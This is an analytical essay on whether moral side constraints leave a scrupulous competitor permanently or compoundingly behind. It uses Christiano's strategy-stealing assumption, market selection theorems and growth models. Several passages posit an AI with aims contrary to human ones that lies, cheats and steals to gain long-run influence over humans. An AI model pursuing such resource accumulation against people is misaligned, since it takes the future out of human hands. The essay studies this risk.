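# One-Time and Compounding Costs of Moral Constraints in Long-Run Competition

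## What moral constraints can cost a competitor

A moral constraint is a rule against a kind of act, such as lying, stealing or killing, that holds even when breaking it would bring an advantage. People, firms and states that keep such rules often compete with others that do not. A contractor that refuses to pay bribes bids against contractors that pay them, and an army that spares civilians may face one that does not. Because the rule limits only one side's options, that side may do worse. Where winning provides the means to win again, it may keep falling behind until it has little influence.

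How much a moral constraint sets a competitor back in the long run depends on whether the loss happens once or recurs. A competitor can lose part of what it has and afterwards grow as fast as everyone else, or it can grow a little more slowly every year. The two kinds of loss can look similar for the first decade and still lead to very different outcomes. Much of the recent writing on the problem comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Researchers there asked whether people with good aims could compete with machines that had other aims. The problem is older than that field and applies to any agents that gather resources and use them to gather more.

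### Rules about means, goals to promote

The standard account of such rules comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that does little more than protect people's rights. Nozick called the rules side constraints. A side constraint limits what an agent may do in pursuing its goals and is not itself one of those goals. Nozick contrasted the constraint "Don't use people in specified ways" with the goal "Minimize the use in specified ways of persons as means." Someone who pursues that goal may have to use one person if that is the only way to stop a worse offender from using several.

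The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a case in which someone is about to murder three people, and a bystander can prevent it only by killing a fourth, innocent person. A bystander whose goal is to minimize murders should kill the fourth person, but a side constraint against murder forbids it. Nozick's reason was that people are separate from one another. A person who goes to the dentist accepts pain now for a benefit later, but when one person suffers for the sake of others, there is no larger being that both suffers and benefits.

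How much a moral commitment restricts a competitor depends heavily on whether it is a goal or a side constraint. Suppose a firm detests bribery. If its goal is to reduce bribery in its trade, it has a reason to pay one bribe to keep a large contract away from the worst briber in the business. If refusing to bribe is a side constraint, it loses the contract. It also can't pay one bribe this year to avoid paying five later, because on the usual reading an agent may not violate a side constraint even to reduce the number of its own violations. This rules out the otherwise obvious strategy of breaking the rule early, growing large and behaving well afterwards.

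Nozick was not this strict in every passage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he left room in a footnote for exceptions to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and one chapter of the book allows some infringements of rights if the offender fully compensates the victim. On that weaker view, a rich enough competitor can infringe those rights and pay the compensation. The encyclopedia entry describes the weaker view as hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. The strict view is the one that disadvantages a competitor, though its ban on aggression still permits force in defence against a threat. How much a constraint disadvantages a competitor will depend on which acts it forbids and which it still allows.

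### The strategy-stealing assumption

According to a well-known argument, a group with good aims need not fall behind. Suppose that AI systems with aims contrary to human ones control 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 percent. One might hope that humans would also have about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. Paul Christiano (2019) explains in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that this hope is reasonable only if, for any strategy the AI uses to gain such influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much.

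Christiano, an alignment researcher, was referring to what he called flexible influence, which its holder can decide how to use later. Money in the bank is flexible in this sense, unlike a finished monument. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run, so a strategy that forced them to decide now would be a poor match for the AI's.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of two-player games. In a game where both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, and both would be certain to win, which is impossible. Christiano kept the name and the idea of copying but relied on a different result for support.

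That result is in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to one. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the environment. The game is symmetric if rearranging the players only rearranges their shares, so that no position is better than another. Taylor proved that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above one, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation. It can do so whatever the unknown fact is, provided that it knows how the other players choose their actions.

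With Christiano's numbers, k is 100, and the proof has the humans divide into 99 groups, each the size of the AI's coalition. Each group independently chooses its members' actions with the same probabilities that the AI's coalition uses. All hundred groups are then the same size and play the same way in a game that favours no player over another, so each can expect 1 percent of the total, and the humans together can expect 99 percent. The humans do not need to be better organized than the AI, since each group has to coordinate only within itself.

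As the discussion under Taylor's post showed, the theorem guarantees a majority only its proportional share, and even this guarantee increases in steps as the coalition grows. In some games, a coalition of just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half. The theorem guarantees a minority nothing, and Taylor constructed symmetric games in which any majority can take nearly everything, which ought to worry anyone who expects few competitors to be scrupulous. She also saw a serious difficulty in copying a rival. The best way to gather resources depends on one's situation, so the majority has to copy how its rival turns a situation into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer that from the rival's behaviour.

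The fixed total is also an idealization, because wars and threats can destroy resources instead of transferring them. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, lists such threats as a separate way the assumption can fail. In the debate around *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, one participant defended the idealization, arguing that for people who care mainly about the far future, the contest after alignment is solved is mostly over a fixed stock of long-run resources, with a few exceptions.

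Christiano listed eleven ways in which his assumption can fail but still judged it a useful approximation. When Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, asked whether it was a proposition or a goal to work towards, Christiano answered that he meant something one could assume for the sake of an argument. One might argue, for example, that a certain AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held. An approximation used this way can tolerate a small error, but not one that keeps growing for as long as the competition lasts.

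### Where scruples enter

Taylor's proof requires that every group in the majority be able to do whatever the minority does. If the minority's policy includes, with some probability, an act that the majority will not commit, the majority groups cannot copy that policy in full. They can substitute another act and copy the rest, but they are then playing differently from their rival, so the proof's step from equal play to equal shares fails. This can happen even when the rules of the game are symmetric, because some players refuse moves that the rules allow.

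The majority's share may hardly change if the forbidden move was never much good or if a permitted one does nearly as well. The theorem cannot determine the size of the loss, because its players choose once and receive their shares once. One could treat a whole history of saving, building and fighting as a single action, but that would hide how the loss builds up over time, which is what we want to know.

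Christiano's list covers scruples under the eleventh failure, which is that people care about things other than their influence on the far future, as most people do. They spend on themselves and their children, and a rival that spends nothing on such things can put more into expansion. Christiano proposed to handle this by considering only people's long-term preferences. Someone who cares less than average about the long term then has less weight in the mix of preferences that shapes it. On this view, an AI that cares more about the future may gain a one-time advantage, but "the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing" don't change.

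He saw that scruples fit this picture less well. People can care about how they acquire resources as well as what they spend them on, and an agent without such scruples could gain an advantage. He thought strong scruples would probably make the assumption false unless a majority could agree to stop the unscrupulous, but he expected the effect to be small.

He gave too little attention to the difference between spending and scruples. A family that spends part of its income can invest the rest exactly as a ruthless investor would and earn the same return on it, but a family that refuses to own certain businesses may earn a different return on everything it invests. The claim that caring about other things gives a rival only a one-time advantage is plausible for some kinds of spending, but extending it to scruples requires a further argument.

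Wei Dai objected, in reply to Christiano, that even a one-time advantage "could still cause us to lose much of the potential value of the universe." He is right that a one-time loss can be large. If a competitor loses nine tenths of its resources at once and then keeps pace forever, most of the good is lost if those resources would have gone to good ends. Judging how bad the outcome is therefore requires both a figure for the size of the loss and a separate argument about whether it tends to grow.

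In a July 2025 public talk on whether goodness can compete over the very long run, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed deontological constraints, or duties that hold regardless of results, among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. He compared a good agent with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to turn the world into paperclips. The paperclip maximizer may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when the good agent is not. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, could in principle use the same tactics as the paperclip maximizer and differ only in what it finally does with the resources, but an agent with duties would have to rule out some of those tactics.

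Carlsmith distinguished this cost from what alignment researchers call an alignment tax. Building an AI that reliably pursues good ends may be technically harder than building one that pursues just any ends, and the tax is the extra time, money or lost performance that results. Better engineering could in principle eliminate it. The cost of a duty, however, comes from the content of the values. Even if engineers succeed completely and an AI does exactly what its honest owner wants, it will refuse to lie and will lose whatever a lie would have gained. Better engineering cannot recover that loss, because the owner wants the AI to refuse. The same is true of a firm whose employees follow its code of conduct to the letter.

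He also conceded, when a questioner pressed him, that the assumption looks weaker if one can choose the rival freely. A bad agent can have scruples too. If two competitors refuse the same acts, neither gains on the other by refusing, however much both give up. A constraint puts a competitor at a disadvantage only against a rival that does not share it, and only if the forbidden act would have helped.

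### A fine and an interest rate

Savings accounts illustrate two kinds of loss. Three savers each deposit 1,000 pounds. The first earns 5 percent a year and serves as the standard of comparison. The second earns the same rate but pays a tenth of her savings as a fine on the first day, which leaves her with 900 pounds. Hers is a level loss, meaning that she loses a fixed fraction of her resources once, and the rest grows at the old rate. The third pays no fine but earns only 4 percent. His is a rate loss, a reduction in the rate of growth that lasts as long as its cause does.

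| Years since the start | Savings after the fine, relative to the saver with no loss | Savings at 4 percent, relative to the saver with no loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 11 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 90% | 62% |
| 100 | 90% | 38% |
| 500 | 90% | under 1% |

For the first ten years, the saver with the lower rate is better off than the one who was fined. In the eleventh year they are almost exactly even. After that, the fined saver still has nine tenths of what the others have, while the saver earning 4 percent falls further behind every year. His thousand pounds still grow to about fifty thousand over a century, which is enough if he only wants to be comfortable. But his wealth relative to the others keeps shrinking, and relative wealth is what counts in a competition for influence.

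A loss that is small or happens on a single day can still slow growth if it recurs. A fine of 1 percent every January, forever, has the same effect as a lower interest rate. So under the same rule against bribery, a firm that turns down one corrupt contract in its whole history has probably suffered a level loss, while a firm that has to refuse a bribe every year may well be growing more slowly because of it.

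Christiano's approximation still holds if moral scruples cause a moderate one-time loss. Humans who start with 99 percent of resources and lose a tenth of them still hold nearly everything. But if scruples lower their growth rate by a percentage point each year, the loss compounds, and starting with 99 percent only delays the point at which the AI holds more than they do. Christiano expected the effect of scruples to be small, but whether the approximation holds in the long run depends on whether that small effect occurs once or every year.

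## How each kind of loss changes resource shares

One formula covers both level losses and rate losses if growth is proportional to size, meaning that an agent with twice the resources gains twice as much each year. Bank deposits grow this way, and a firm roughly does too if it can keep opening branches as profitable as its existing ones. If growth follows a different rule, a deficit can close or widen by itself and the formula fails.

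### The odds formula

Suppose that the rival's resources grow at a rate g and the constrained agent's at g − δ, where δ is the growth-rate gap. After t years, the rival has grown by a factor of e^(gt) and the constrained agent by a factor of e^((g − δ)t). Dividing the second by the first cancels g and leaves e^(−δt). Whether both sides grow at about 2 percent or about 20 percent makes no difference to their relative position, which depends only on the gap between them. If the constrained agent also loses a fraction c of its resources once, the ratio shrinks by a further factor of 1 − c. Let the odds be the constrained agent's resources divided by the rival's. Then

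odds(t) = odds(0) × (1 − c) × e^(−δt)

The constrained agent's resource share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Two equal competitors have odds of 1 and half the total each. If the constrained agent loses a tenth of its resources, the odds fall to 0.9 and its share falls permanently to 0.9/1.9, or 47.4 percent. The final share is the same whether the loss happens on the first day or in year 300.

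A group with 99 percent of total resources has odds of 99 to 1. If it grows more slowly than the rest, its share falls to half when e^(δt) reaches 99, which happens when δt is about 4.6. That takes about 460 years if the growth-rate gap δ is one percentage point per year, and about 4,600 years if it is a tenth of a point.

| Starting share | After a 10% level loss | After 100 years of a 1-point gap | After 500 years of a 1-point gap |
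|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.9% | 97.3% | 40% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 3.9% | under 0.1% |

A large group's decline is easy to miss at first because it is slow. With a one-point gap, a group that starts at 99 percent still holds 91 percent after 230 years. Over the next 230 years, it loses another 41 points and falls to 50 percent.

A level loss and a rate loss do equal damage when e^(−δt) equals 1 − c, which gives a break-even time of −ln(1 − c)/δ. A 10 percent level loss equals a one-point gap sustained for 10.5 years. The savers at 4 and 5 percent took eleven years to reach this point because their bank added interest only once a year. A 90 percent level loss equals a one-point gap sustained for 230 years. An agent that cares only about its final share should therefore give up 90 percent of its resources today to escape a permanent one-point gap if it expects the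 competition to last longer than 230 years.

The effect of a growth-rate gap on relative size depends on the sum of the yearly gaps over the whole competition, so the gap can vary from year to year. Ten years at 5 percentage points and a hundred years at half a point both add up to 0.5, and both leave the constrained agent with 61 percent of the relative size it would have had. Once the constraint stops binding, the agent's share stops falling, and the rate loss has had the same effect as a level loss of 39 percent.

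### Endless races and finite ones

According to the formula, the constrained agent's share approaches zero over time for any growth-rate gap above zero. This conclusion requires expansion to continue forever. If expansion stops, perhaps because the competitors reach physical limits, the cumulative gap stops growing too.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival multiplies its resources by 10^50 before growth ends for both sides. That is about 115 e-foldings, where an e-folding is growth by a factor of e (about 2.718). At 5 percent a year, this growth would take about 2,300 years.

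When total growth is fixed, it helps to measure the gap as a proportion of the rival's growth rate. An agent that grows 1 percent more slowly, at 4.95 percent a year against 5, completes 1 percent fewer e-foldings and finishes about 1.15 behind. Its relative size is then 32 percent of what it would otherwise have been. For an agent that grows 0.1 percent more slowly, the figure is 89 percent. These figures don't depend on the speed of the race. If both sides grew ten times as fast, the race would end ten times sooner with the same result.

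Over 10^50-fold growth, a group that starts with 99 percent of resources can therefore tolerate some loss of growth, but not much. If its growth rate is 2 percent lower in relative terms, it finishes with 91 percent of the total. At 4 percent lower it finishes with about half, and at 8 percent lower with about 1 percent. Cutting a 5 percent growth rate by a full percentage point slows growth by a fifth, which would reduce the ratio of the group's resources to everyone else's to a ten-billionth of its starting value. Whether a growth penalty is small depends on how much growth is still to come.

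### A tenth for the future

Christiano used the same split, with 99 percent of resources for humans and 1 percent for the AI, to illustrate the loss from caring about other things. The AI devotes all its resources to influencing the long-run future, while the humans devote only a tenth of theirs. How much influence the humans lose depends on which quantity that tenth is taken from.

If the humans divide their endowment once, they spend most of it on themselves and put the rest, 9.9 percent of the world's resources, into the contest, while the AI puts in its 1 percent. Both funds then grow at the same rate, so the AI ends up with about 9 percent of long-run influence instead of 1 percent. A group that starts with 99 percent can take this level loss of nine tenths and still keep a large majority.

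Suppose instead that everyone's resources earn 5 percent a year and that the humans reinvest a tenth of the return and consume the rest. Their resources then grow at 0.5 percent a year and the AI's at 5 percent. The AI holds half of all resources within about 102 years, and the human share keeps shrinking towards zero.

In a third case, humans differ in how much they reinvest. People who own a tenth of human wealth reinvest all their returns, while the rest consume all of theirs and merely maintain their capital. In the first year, this society reinvests a tenth of its returns overall, just like the society in which everyone reinvests a tenth. But the full reinvestors keep pace with the AI and come to own nearly all human wealth. After 102 years, when the other society holds half of all resources, this one still holds 91 percent, and its share never falls below about 90.8 percent. A group's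 average reinvestment rate is therefore a poor guide to its prospects. If any members keep pace with the rival, the group eventually grows as fast as its fastest-growing members. Christiano's claim that caring less about the future costs only a one-time loss holds for this society and for the one that divides its endowment once.

Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's value, and he was not sure the loss would happen only once. He also found it too glib to go by how much people care about the long term now, because they might conclude on reflection that they should have given it far more weight. If so, the spending is partly a mistake, and so is giving up the influence. The size of the mistake depends heavily on the fraction of resources people leave to the future. Leaving a tenth reduces the human share from 99 to about 91 percent, which is bad but preserves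 most of the value, while leaving a hundredth reduces it to just under half. I would not call either loss negligible, and a household that saves little for its own old age may well leave less than a hundredth to the far future.

Christiano replied that he did worry about people neglecting the long-term future, particularly by handing their resources to an AI with other aims because it seemed a good idea at the time. Such gifts reduce the humans' share more than the formula's level loss does, because the rival gains what the humans lose. If humans held 99 percent of resources and destroyed a tenth of what they had, they would still hold 98.9 percent of what remained, but giving that tenth to the AI would leave them with 89.1 percent.

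### Traders who lose out to other traders

Economists have studied this kind of competition as the market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets shift wealth to traders who make good decisions until the others have negligible influence. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a firm that fails to maximize its returns will tend to lose resources, whether or not its managers calculate anything. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys what economists have proved since then, beginning with an example that works much like the odds formula.

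Traders bet repeatedly on a random event, such as a coin toss. They can buy one asset that pays a pound after heads and another that pays a pound after tails. Every trader has logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to her satisfaction. She maximizes her expected utility by saving the same fraction of her wealth in every round and dividing her savings between the two assets in proportion to the probabilities she believes in. The traders' combined bets set the prices, but everyone pays the same prices, so prices cancel out of the ratio of one trader's wealth to another's, as g did in the odds formula.

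Suppose two traders save the same share of their wealth and bet on a fair coin. One correctly gives heads a probability of 50 percent, and the other gives it 60 percent. The mistaken trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails, so one heads and one tails leave it at 0.96 of its starting level. Since heads and tails come up about equally often in the long run, she falls behind by an average of about 2 percent a round. Losses from saving less also compound. A trader who keeps 94 percent of her wealth each round falls behind one who keeps 95 percent by about 1 percent a round, however the coin lands.

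Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index. A trader's index is the logarithm of her discount factor minus a measure of the error in her beliefs. The discount factor is the weight she gives to satisfaction next period relative to satisfaction now. In the coin example, it is also the fraction of her wealth she saves, and the difference between two traders' indices is δ, the average gap between their growth rates. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning her consumption tends to zero.

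The result also holds without coins or logarithmic utility. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove it for any Pareto-optimal allocation, one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In such an allocation, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who vanishes, and attitudes to risk have no effect. Competitive markets reach a Pareto-optimal allocation if they are complete, meaning that traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. The proof assumes a finite number of traders who live forever and maximize expected utility by their own beliefs. It also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption to them rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero, and that the total available for consumption stays within fixed bounds. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, had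 earlier shown for a more specific economy that, if some of a group of equally patient traders have correct expectations, only those traders survive.

Blume and Easley's first theorem, from 1992, appears to conflict with this. As Sandroni summarises it, if all traders follow the same savings rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of next period's outcome end up with all the wealth. If nobody does so, the most accurate predictors need not come out ahead. The results differ because traders in the later theorems also choose how much to save. When saving is fixed, an accurate trader with an unusual appetite for risk can still bet in a way that makes her wealth grow slowly. In the 1992 model, wealth flows to the rule of behaviour that gives a trader's share the highest expected growth rate, and if exactly one trader uses that rule, he ends up with all the wealth.

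That criterion depends only on what traders do, so it applies to moral scruples even though none of these papers discusses them. A trader who knows the coin is fair but has a moral reason to put 60 percent of her savings on heads falls behind as fast as the trader who is mistaken about the coin. If she refuses to buy the heads asset at all, she loses everything the first time the coin lands heads, because no other asset in that economy pays off then.

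The theorems also apply to Christiano's example. In a complete market of bounded size, a trader vanishes if she is less patient than a rival whose beliefs are as accurate as hers, even if both know the true probabilities. This supports treating the cost as a rate loss for people who keep consuming a larger fraction of their wealth than the AI does. They avoid vanishing only if some of them are as patient as the AI, or if the AI's beliefs are wrong enough to cancel its advantage in patience.

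### When the theorems fail

When competitors gather resources in order to gather more, the economy grows, which breaks the assumption that total consumption stays within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley show that in a growing economy, survival also depends on how quickly a trader's satisfaction levels off as she gets richer. A trader whose wants are soon met saves less for a future in which she will be rich anyway, so her share can fall toward zero even if she is as patient and well informed as her rivals. Suppose doubling consumption halves the value of an extra pound for one trader and cuts it to a quarter for another. By Blume and Easley's formula, if the economy grows 3 percent a year, the second trader is at the same disadvantage as if she discounted the future by 3 percentage points more. A rival whose desire for resources never levels off therefore has an advantage over ordinary people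 even if neither is morally constrained.

Incomplete markets cause a different failure. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient traders invest in the only asset available. One knows that it doubles his money each period, and the other wrongly believes that it triples hers. The optimist saves more because she expects a higher return. By the tenth period, the trader with correct beliefs has 2.5 percent of their joint wealth, down from half. He can't profit from her mistake because there is no market where he can bet against her. With complete markets, her share would shrink toward zero instead. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but a trader who morally objects to certain contracts might be in a similar position, shut out of markets that everyone else can use.

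Even equal survival indices do not guarantee steady shares. If one trader thinks a fair coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and another thinks it has a 40 percent chance, neither has an advantage on average. Their relative wealth then changes at random, and each of them repeatedly comes to hold nearly everything. A trader keeps a constant share only by making the same bets as her rival, so replacing a forbidden strategy with a different one of equal average growth would not keep her share steady.

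Under uncertainty, δ has to be a difference in the average growth of the logarithm of wealth, not in average return. A bet that doubles the stake or cuts it to 40 percent, with equal chances, has an average return of 20 percent, but one win and one loss leave only 80 percent of the stake. In 1991, Bradford DeLong and three other economists argued that noise traders, who take too much risk because they underestimate it, could still survive as a group. Most would fail, but the lucky few would grow fast enough to raise the group's share of wealth.

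Blume and Easley answer that this argument misuses the law of large numbers by letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does. With any fixed number of traders, however large, each noise trader's share tends to zero over time, and so does the group's total share. Likewise, a scrupulous group can't rely on its luckiest members to preserve its share if all its members have the same growth-rate gap. The society with a minority of full reinvestors survived because that minority had no gap.

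### How slowly wealth moves

The theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, so they don't show how long it takes. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled an economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive in the limit, but in his calibrations the process is "excessively slow".

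In the coin example, a trader who gives heads a probability of 51 percent multiplies her wealth by 1.02 after heads and by 0.98 after tails, which leaves her with 0.9996 of her starting wealth after one of each. Her wealth therefore grows about 0.02 percentage points per round more slowly than an accurate trader's. If a round lasts a year, her wealth relative to the accurate trader's takes about 3,500 years to halve. The gap in growth rates increases roughly with the square of the error, so an error ten times as large makes it about a hundred times as large. By the same arithmetic, a scruple that shifts a trader's bets only slightly away from the best ones may cost her almost nothing for thousands of years.

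Even small differences in saving can outweigh small errors in betting, because halving the difference between two savings rates only halves the gap in growth rates. The trader who puts the probability at 51 percent would overtake an accurate rival in the long run if she saved 95.03 percent of her wealth each round and he saved 95 percent. Similarly, in Yan's model, even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs to dominate the market.

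## How the law of growth changes the answer

The odds formula holds only when growth is proportional to size, and in many competitions it isn't. A farmer who doubles his tractors but not his land won't double his harvest. A software firm that doubles its customers may more than double its profits, because it only has to write each program once. The same moral constraint could leave the farmer a few percent worse off and the software firm without most of its market.

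A single equation covers these cases:

dx/dt = s·x^a

Here x is an agent's resources, s is its reinvestment rate and a is the returns to scale. Doubling the resources doubles the yearly gain if a is 1, as in the odds formula, but raises it by only 41 percent if a is 0.5 and quadruples it if a is 2. A moral constraint can either reduce x once or reduce s for as long as it binds. A rule that lowers every return by 1 percent has the same effect as reinvesting 1 percent less.

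### Diminishing returns

Returns diminish when an agent can't reproduce something it needs, such as land or skilled workers. Dividing both sides of the equation by x^a and integrating gives

x(t)^(1−a) = x(0)^(1−a) + (1 − a)·s·t

When a is below 1, the last term eventually becomes much larger than the starting stock. If two agents have reinvestment rates s1 and s2, the ratio of their stocks therefore approaches (s1/s2)^(1/(1−a)), regardless of how much each started with.

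With a at 0.5, the exponent is 2, so an agent that reinvests 1 percent less than its rival ends up with 0.99², or about 98 percent, of the rival's resources. The constraint applies every year, but the loss stops at 2 percent because an agent with fewer resources earns more on each unit. A one-time loss shrinks toward zero as a percentage of the rival's resources. Suppose two agents both reinvest everything, but one starts with 100 units and the other, after a fine, with 90. When the first has 400, the second has 380, and when the first reaches 10,000, the second is only 1 percent behind.

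Reinvesting 1 percent less causes a lasting loss of about 10 percent if a is 0.9 and 63 percent if a is 0.99. When a is 0.99, the loss also takes a very long time to level off, so the limit on it would help the agent little. If growth starts at 5 percent a year, the agent falls 4.7 percent behind in the first century, compared with 4.9 percent under constant returns.

Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, applied this equation to a whole economy that saves a fixed fraction of its output. With a constant workforce, capital follows the equation up to a constant factor. With a steadily growing workforce, capital per worker settles at a level proportional to s^(1/(1−a)), so two economies that differ only in saving end up in the same ratio as before. If a is a third, an economy that saves 1 percent less has 1.5 percent less capital and 0.5 percent less output per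 worker in the long run. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow explained that a country that permanently raises its saving rate reaches a higher level of output, but grows faster only for a while before returning to its earlier growth rate.

Solow's 1956 paper also contains two exceptions. In one, capital per worker can settle at either a low or a high level, with an unstable level in between, where "any accidental disturbance will be magnified over time." A small fine that pushes an economy from just above the middle level to just below it sends it to the low level permanently. In the other, the return on extra capital keeps falling but never falls far enough to stop capital per worker from growing without limit. De La Grandville shows in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow* that this happens when capital can replace labour easily enough,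 and that the permanent growth rate then depends on the saving rate. Diminishing returns therefore limit the loss from a moral constraint only if the return on capital falls far enough.

### Level effects and growth effects

Economists call a lasting change in the amount of output a level effect and a lasting change in its growth rate a growth effect. They have argued for decades about whether more research produces a level effect or a growth effect. In Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), technology grows because firms invest in it for profit, and the stock of human capital determines the growth rate, so increasing that stock has a growth effect.

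Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reduces the disagreement to one exponent. New ideas per year equal a constant times the number of researchers times A^a, where A is the stock of existing ideas. Romer's model sets a to exactly 1, so each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock, and a society that moves more of its workers into research grows faster forever. The model also implies that a growing population should make the growth rate rise exponentially, which did not happen in the twentieth century. Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) modified Romer's model to fit the evidence by setting a below 1. The share of workers in research then changes only the level of income. The long-run stock of ideas again depends on research productivity raised to the power 1/(1−a), so if a is 0.5, a rule that makes research 1 percent less productive reduces that stock by about 2 percent.

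Other economists, including Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, restored the growth effect by assuming that a larger population develops more kinds of product, which leaves the research effort on each product unchanged. Jones points out that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. The growth effect also requires an exponent of 1.

In Jones's version, income per person still grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to population growth. Two societies with different research efforts grow at the same rate, but one has a lower income than the other. Centuries of steady exponential growth therefore don't show that handicaps compound, because the growth may come from an input, such as population, that rises for reasons outside the competitors' control. If competitors could buy or build that input, it would belong in x, and a would be higher.

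### Increasing returns

Returns can increase when an agent can reproduce all its physical inputs and apply each new idea everywhere at once. Open Philanthropy described this pattern in the world economy, where a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double faster. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reached a similar result for an economy in which machines take over enough of the work. Capital and technology would then have increasing returns by themselves, although a few tasks that nobody can automate might limit overall growth.

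With a at 2, the solution is 1/x(t) = 1/x(0) − s·t. If both competitors reinvest everything (s = 1) and one starts at 1 and the other at 0.99, the difference between their reciprocals stays at about 0.0101. This hardly matters while both competitors are small. When the leader reaches 10, the other has 9.1. But the other has only about 50 when the leader reaches 100, and about 90 when the leader reaches 1,000, by which point a one-time loss of 1 percent has grown to 91 percent.

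The next table shows the effect of three small handicaps under each law of growth. Apart from the handicap, both agents start at size 1 and reinvest everything. The figures give the handicapped agent's size relative to its rival's when the rival reaches 1,000.

| Returns to scale (a) | 1% lost at the start | 1% lower reinvestment throughout | Start delayed by 0.01 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 98.1% | 99.97% |
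| 1 | 99% | 93.3% | 99% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Under increasing returns, losing 1 percent once is almost as bad for the agent as losing 1 percent in every period. Wei Dai's worry about one-time losses is strongest here, because a single loss grows even if no others follow.

In the equation, the leader's resources become infinite at time 1, while the other agent still has 99 units. This is not a realistic forecast. If the unit of time is a decade, the leader grows from 100 to 1,000 units in about 33 days, then tenfold again in three days and again in eight hours. Some limit on energy, materials or the speed of construction would stop this long before the decade was up. The useful figure is the ratio between the competitors when the law breaks down, and what happens to that ratio afterward depends on the law that replaces it. If diminishing returns set in, the laggard catches up. Even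 mild increasing returns can leave the laggard far behind if growth lasts long enough. When a is 1.1, an agent that starts 1 percent behind is still only 2 percent behind after thousandfold growth, but if the leader grows 10^50-fold, it has about 10^20 times as much as the other.

Increasing returns favour large groups as well as early leaders. With a at 2, an agent's growth rate is s·x. A group with 99 percent of all resources that grew as a single economy would outgrow a rival with 1 percent, even if it reinvested at a tenth of the rival's rate. If the group were split into 99 separate economies, each the size of the rival's, each would fall behind the rival. The division into groups that Taylor's proof relies on would therefore be a very bad strategy under increasing returns.

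Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same equation to countries once AI can do all human work. If a country can then turn output into more labour, the largest economy grows fastest, and its share of world output approaches 100 percent. But the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other countries traded among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world on size alone, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output.

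Forethought expects such a lead to be temporary unless the leader uses it to seize something lasting, because once technology reaches its limits, the leader stops growing and the others catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the remaining energy before the others caught up, which would make its lead permanent. Forethought calls its conclusions tentative, and nobody knows whether claims in space would follow economic size. The same thing could happen on earth, though, if early competitors took all the good land before a later one arrived.

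### The cost of a delay

Some scruples cause delay. An agent may wait for permission where its rival does not, and then proceed exactly as the rival did. If the delay lasts T years and happens once, the agent is always as large afterward as it would have been T years earlier without the delay. Under exponential growth at rate g, its size is a fixed fraction, e^(−gT), of what it would otherwise have been. A two-year delay at 5 percent growth leaves it 9.5 percent smaller. Under diminishing returns, growth slows down, so a two-year delay makes less and less difference to relative size.

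Under increasing returns, a delay leaves the agent further behind, relative to its rival, the longer growth continues. With a at 2 and a decade as the unit of time, the delay in the table is about five weeks. It reduces the agent's relative size by 1 percent at first, by half when the rival reaches 100 units, and by 91 percent when the rival reaches 1,000. A delay also does more damage if it comes later, so a scrupulous agent in this regime should do its waiting early. If the agent keeps pace until both have 100 units and then pauses for five weeks, the rival passes 1,000 before the pause ends.

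Repeated delays need not add up. Suppose that a firm reviews every new technique for two years before adopting it. If it can review many techniques at once, it stays two years behind the frontier. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) describes such a lag in the first of its two models. Technology in use grows as fast as the frontier but stays at a constant fraction of it, again e^(−gT). With a frontier growing at 3 percent a year, a permanent two-year review keeps the firm's technology about 6 percent below the frontier. The firm's technology would grow more slowly than the frontier if the firm had to finish each review before starting the next and the queue kept getting longer.

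### Learning from the leader

In the equation dx/dt = s·x^a, competitors never learn from one another, but a follower can often copy what the leader had to discover. Nelson and Phelps began their study of why education pays with American farmers. Better-educated farmers adopted productive innovations earlier, while it was prudent for the others to wait until a neighbour had succeeded with them.

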